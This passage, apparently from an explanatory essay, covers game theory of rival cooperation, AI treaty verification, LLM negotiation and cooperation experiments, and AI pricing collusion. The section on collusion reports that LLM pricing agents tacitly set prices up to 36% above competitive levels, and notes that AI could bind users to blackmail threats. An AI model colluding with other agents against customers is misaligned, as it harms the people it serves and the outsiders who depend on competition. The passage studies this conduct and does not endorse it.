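dᵏ ≥ 2/3.

If a rival notices cheating after one period, d has to be at least 0.67. If it takes four periods, d has to be about 0.90. A chance that the contest will end lowers d, as impatience does. An actor that cares about next year as much as this year, but sees a one-in-five chance each year that the contest will end, has a d of 0.8. That is high enough if its rival notices cheating after one year, but too low if the rival takes two.

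More competitors make an agreement harder to keep. With n actors, each gets 100/n by holding back and 100/n² by racing, while a lone cheat still gets 100. The condition becomes dᵏ ≥ n/(n + 1), which gives these minimum values of d:

| Number of actors | Others notice after 1 period | Others notice after 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Penalties can make up for slow detection, but they may have to be large. With two actors, a d of 0.8 and a delay of four periods, the agreement fails. It would hold if the cheat had to pay a fine of about 235 on discovery, more than twice the whole prize for a period. It would also hold without a fine if discovery took only one period.

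The calculation assumes that the victim can still race after discovering the fraud. If cheating wins the contest permanently, the cheat gets 100 forever and the agreement will fail however patient the parties are. This is the main difficulty for AI developers who think a rival may be close to a decisive lead. The same problem arises between civilisations in space. Two that discount the future by a tenth of a percent a year could tolerate a delay of about 400 years in detecting a breach, but only if the victim were still there to respond.

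Several proposals for AI treaties would in effect make k smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers how governments could locate AI computers, check that known ones aren't used for a large training run, and confirm that tests of a model are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes accounting for all large-scale use of AI computing, so that an inspector can match each use to a permitted activity. Hidden computers would remain a problem, so it matters that governments can locate them.

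Detection and punishment are usually separate jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance with nuclear agreements and refers apparent breaches to states, which decide what to do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that tamper-proof hardware could do both, because it would block forbidden work. But governments would first have to agree to install it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes they already have a strong will to cooperate.

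### Whether AI can help rivals agree

Some agreements never happen because negotiating them would cost more than they are worth. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a writer who wants payment from AI companies for the use of their work. Negotiating each licence is too expensive today, but AI systems acting for the two sides might do it cheaply. Hospitals and insurers could use similar systems to settle disputed criteria. The two builders would benefit less, because their truce is easy to describe but hard to enforce.

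Language models can negotiate contracts that solve this second problem, at least in a game. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of a model cross a board where each move onto a coloured square uses up a chip of that colour. One player's starting chips are almost all red and the other's are almost all blue. Each player gets 20 points for finishing and 5 for every chip left over. In one version, players promise to use their own chips for some of each other's later moves, but can then break the promise.

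In another version, the players first negotiate a contract, either in ordinary language or as executable code, and the game automatically carries it out. Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards and found that these contracts can produce better joint results than ordinary trading. Without contracts, the models did poorly when only one player needed the other's help. That is encouraging for small firms dealing with large ones, but real firms would need a court or a payment system to carry out the contract.

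*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several ways to encourage cooperation. The researchers had six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. Depending on the version, players met the same partners repeatedly, met changing partners whose records they could see, could hand their decisions to a mediator, or could agree on payments tied to what each did. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models scored best.

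| Aid to cooperation | Mixed group of models | After users switch to better performers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, with records of their past rounds | 32% | Not calculated |
| Changing partners, with longer chains of records | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% | 100% |

Optimisation pressure therefore favoured or discouraged cooperation depending on the rules. Without any aid to cooperation, it drove out GPT-4o, an older model that still cooperated about half the time. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, models did better by cooperating, and selection favoured those that did. Results were weakest when partners changed, as they would for many AI systems in an open market.

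Tewolde and colleagues prove that each aid can make cooperation an equilibrium (for records, if they go back far enough), but universal defection is still an equilibrium too. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. By the reasoning used for the prize of 100, d must be at least 0.5 for cooperation to be an equilibrium. In the experiment, the chance of another round was 0.8. The models often failed to cooperate even though the incentives were sufficient.

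Other experiments also suggest that models respond to incentives less sensibly than the formula assumes:

- In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups of models had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. Most models gave roughly their fair share at every level of risk, including zero.
- People cooperate much more with a fixed partner than with changing ones. Most of the open models tested in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) cooperated a lot in both situations or cooperated more with changing partners.
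- *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that cooperation declined when models could recall more of the past, although players had a 99% chance of another round and a longer memory should make cheating easier to punish.

Whether a model cooperates may depend more on its supplier than on the situation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models of similar strategic skill. Anthropic's four leading models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. But a model that usually cooperates may stop when its user wants to win. When Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points in a single round, the newer ones, including one of Anthropic's, almost always defected.

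A user could choose an AI system that visibly rules out cheating. In the model in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), this wins the trust of people who cooperate with those who cooperate with them, but selfish people exploit it. The selfish then earn more and become more common, until too few cooperators are left to make the commitment worthwhile. This doesn't have to happen if users can see which AI the other side has and refuse to deal with anyone whose system is free to cheat. Both kinds of people may then adopt the restricted system. An online seller could use this protection, but the honest builder couldn't, because a bidder can't refuse a rival.

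Negotiation can also become a contest. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found large differences between models that bargained with each other as buyers and sellers, and more powerful models could get better deals. That would give each side a reason to pay for a stronger negotiator, even if two strong negotiators would reach the same price as two weak ones.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

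Whatever helps rivals stop wasting money can also help them overcharge their customers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that after German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. These algorithms were simpler than today's language models.

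*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses research by Fish and colleagues on *autonomous algorithmic collusion*, in which algorithms set prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude. Earlier pricing algorithms often needed long training to do this, and rivals could exploit them. Language models can follow ordinary instructions in many markets, so those barriers may matter less.

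In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what makes such collusion break down. They had language models set prices repeatedly and varied how far ahead each was told to look. Two patient models charged about 22% more than the competitive price, while two told to consider only the present did not exceed it. Prices were 10% above the competitive level when only one model was patient, and 7% above it when one could see less of its rival's past prices. These results fit the repeated-game condition, since impatience lowers d and poor data make cheating harder to detect.

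Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient models, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning algorithm also prevented lasting collusion, but pairing a large model with a smaller version didn't, because the smaller one followed the larger one's prices. Sellers in real markets differ in many ways at once, so collusion may be less common there than in experiments with identical sellers. But firms that try to improve their systems may cause collusion unintentionally. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), repeatedly revising two sellers' shared instructions made tacit collusion stable.

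Customers can lose even when the parties they deal with are not rivals and have made no agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the same biases in customers' AI shopping assistants. A law against agreements between competitors would be hard to apply to this behavior.

Whether an agreement to limit competition is a useful truce or a cartel depends on what the competition was doing for outsiders. The client loses nothing of value if the builders agree to submit one-page bids, but pays more if they agree not to undercut each other. AI developers could similarly agree on tests before release and still compete on price. Secrecy, numerous competitors and varied algorithms protect customers from cartels but also make useful truces harder to keep. It is therefore safer for an exchange, a regulator or a client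 to set a narrow limit than for the competitors to write their own, provided that whoever sets it doesn't profit from the competition.

### Whether AI makes races worse or better overall

The general case for pessimism is that AI gives competitors more ways to gain by sacrificing something else. In one example from AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, shoppers currently don't notice small price differences, so firms can treat workers better than they have to. If AI assistants always found the lowest price, firms could no longer do this, and many workers would be worse off so that customers could save very little. In another, competition forces firms to use AI to find more effective pesticides whose harm is harder to trace.

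AI Impacts also gives two counterarguments. First, its researchers know of no case in which this kind of competition ended in anything like human extinction, so even if AI makes it worse, the result may fall far short of that. Second, AI could improve matters, for example by showing rivals who is ahead, since people race harder when the outcome is in doubt. The models of AI development only partly support that example, because the same information can make closely matched rivals more reckless. In AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the main objection is that nobody knows whether AI will improve or worsen the very large number of competitive situations in the world.

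Hammond and colleagues accept that AI could search for settlements people would miss, monitor agreements and act as a mediator. They also point out that AI systems can make promises people can't. For example, an AI system could be built to erase a rival's secrets after seeing them, which a person can't reliably do. An AI inspector might examine a company's unreleased model, report only whether the model breaks an agreed limit, and keep nothing else. That would remove one of the better reasons for refusing inspection, which is that it could expose the company's secrets.

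The same power to commit makes threats more believable. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead. It could deter an attack, but a false alarm would leave little chance to reconsider. AI systems that can bind their users to a truce could also bind them to carry out blackmail threats, or commit two sides to incompatible demands that neither can withdraw.

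AI probably makes wasteful races worse for now, because using it to compete is easier than using it to reach agreements. A hospital can buy medical coding software, and an applicant can generate a hundred application letters, without permission. Contracts, inspections and shared limits need either the consent of rivals or an authority that can impose them. The evidence for competitive uses is also stronger. AI has already changed real job applications and probably hospital bills, but it has helped rivals cooperate mostly in games whose rules enforce the agreement.

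The balance could change fairly quickly where an authority already exists. An online marketplace that can suspend sellers, or a regulator that can fine insurers, could use AI to spot breaches sooner and so would need smaller penalties. Between rival states, AI could reveal cheating sooner, but somebody would still have to respond. Better evidence would come from AI-negotiated agreements between real competitors who had the opportunity and a good reason to cheat.
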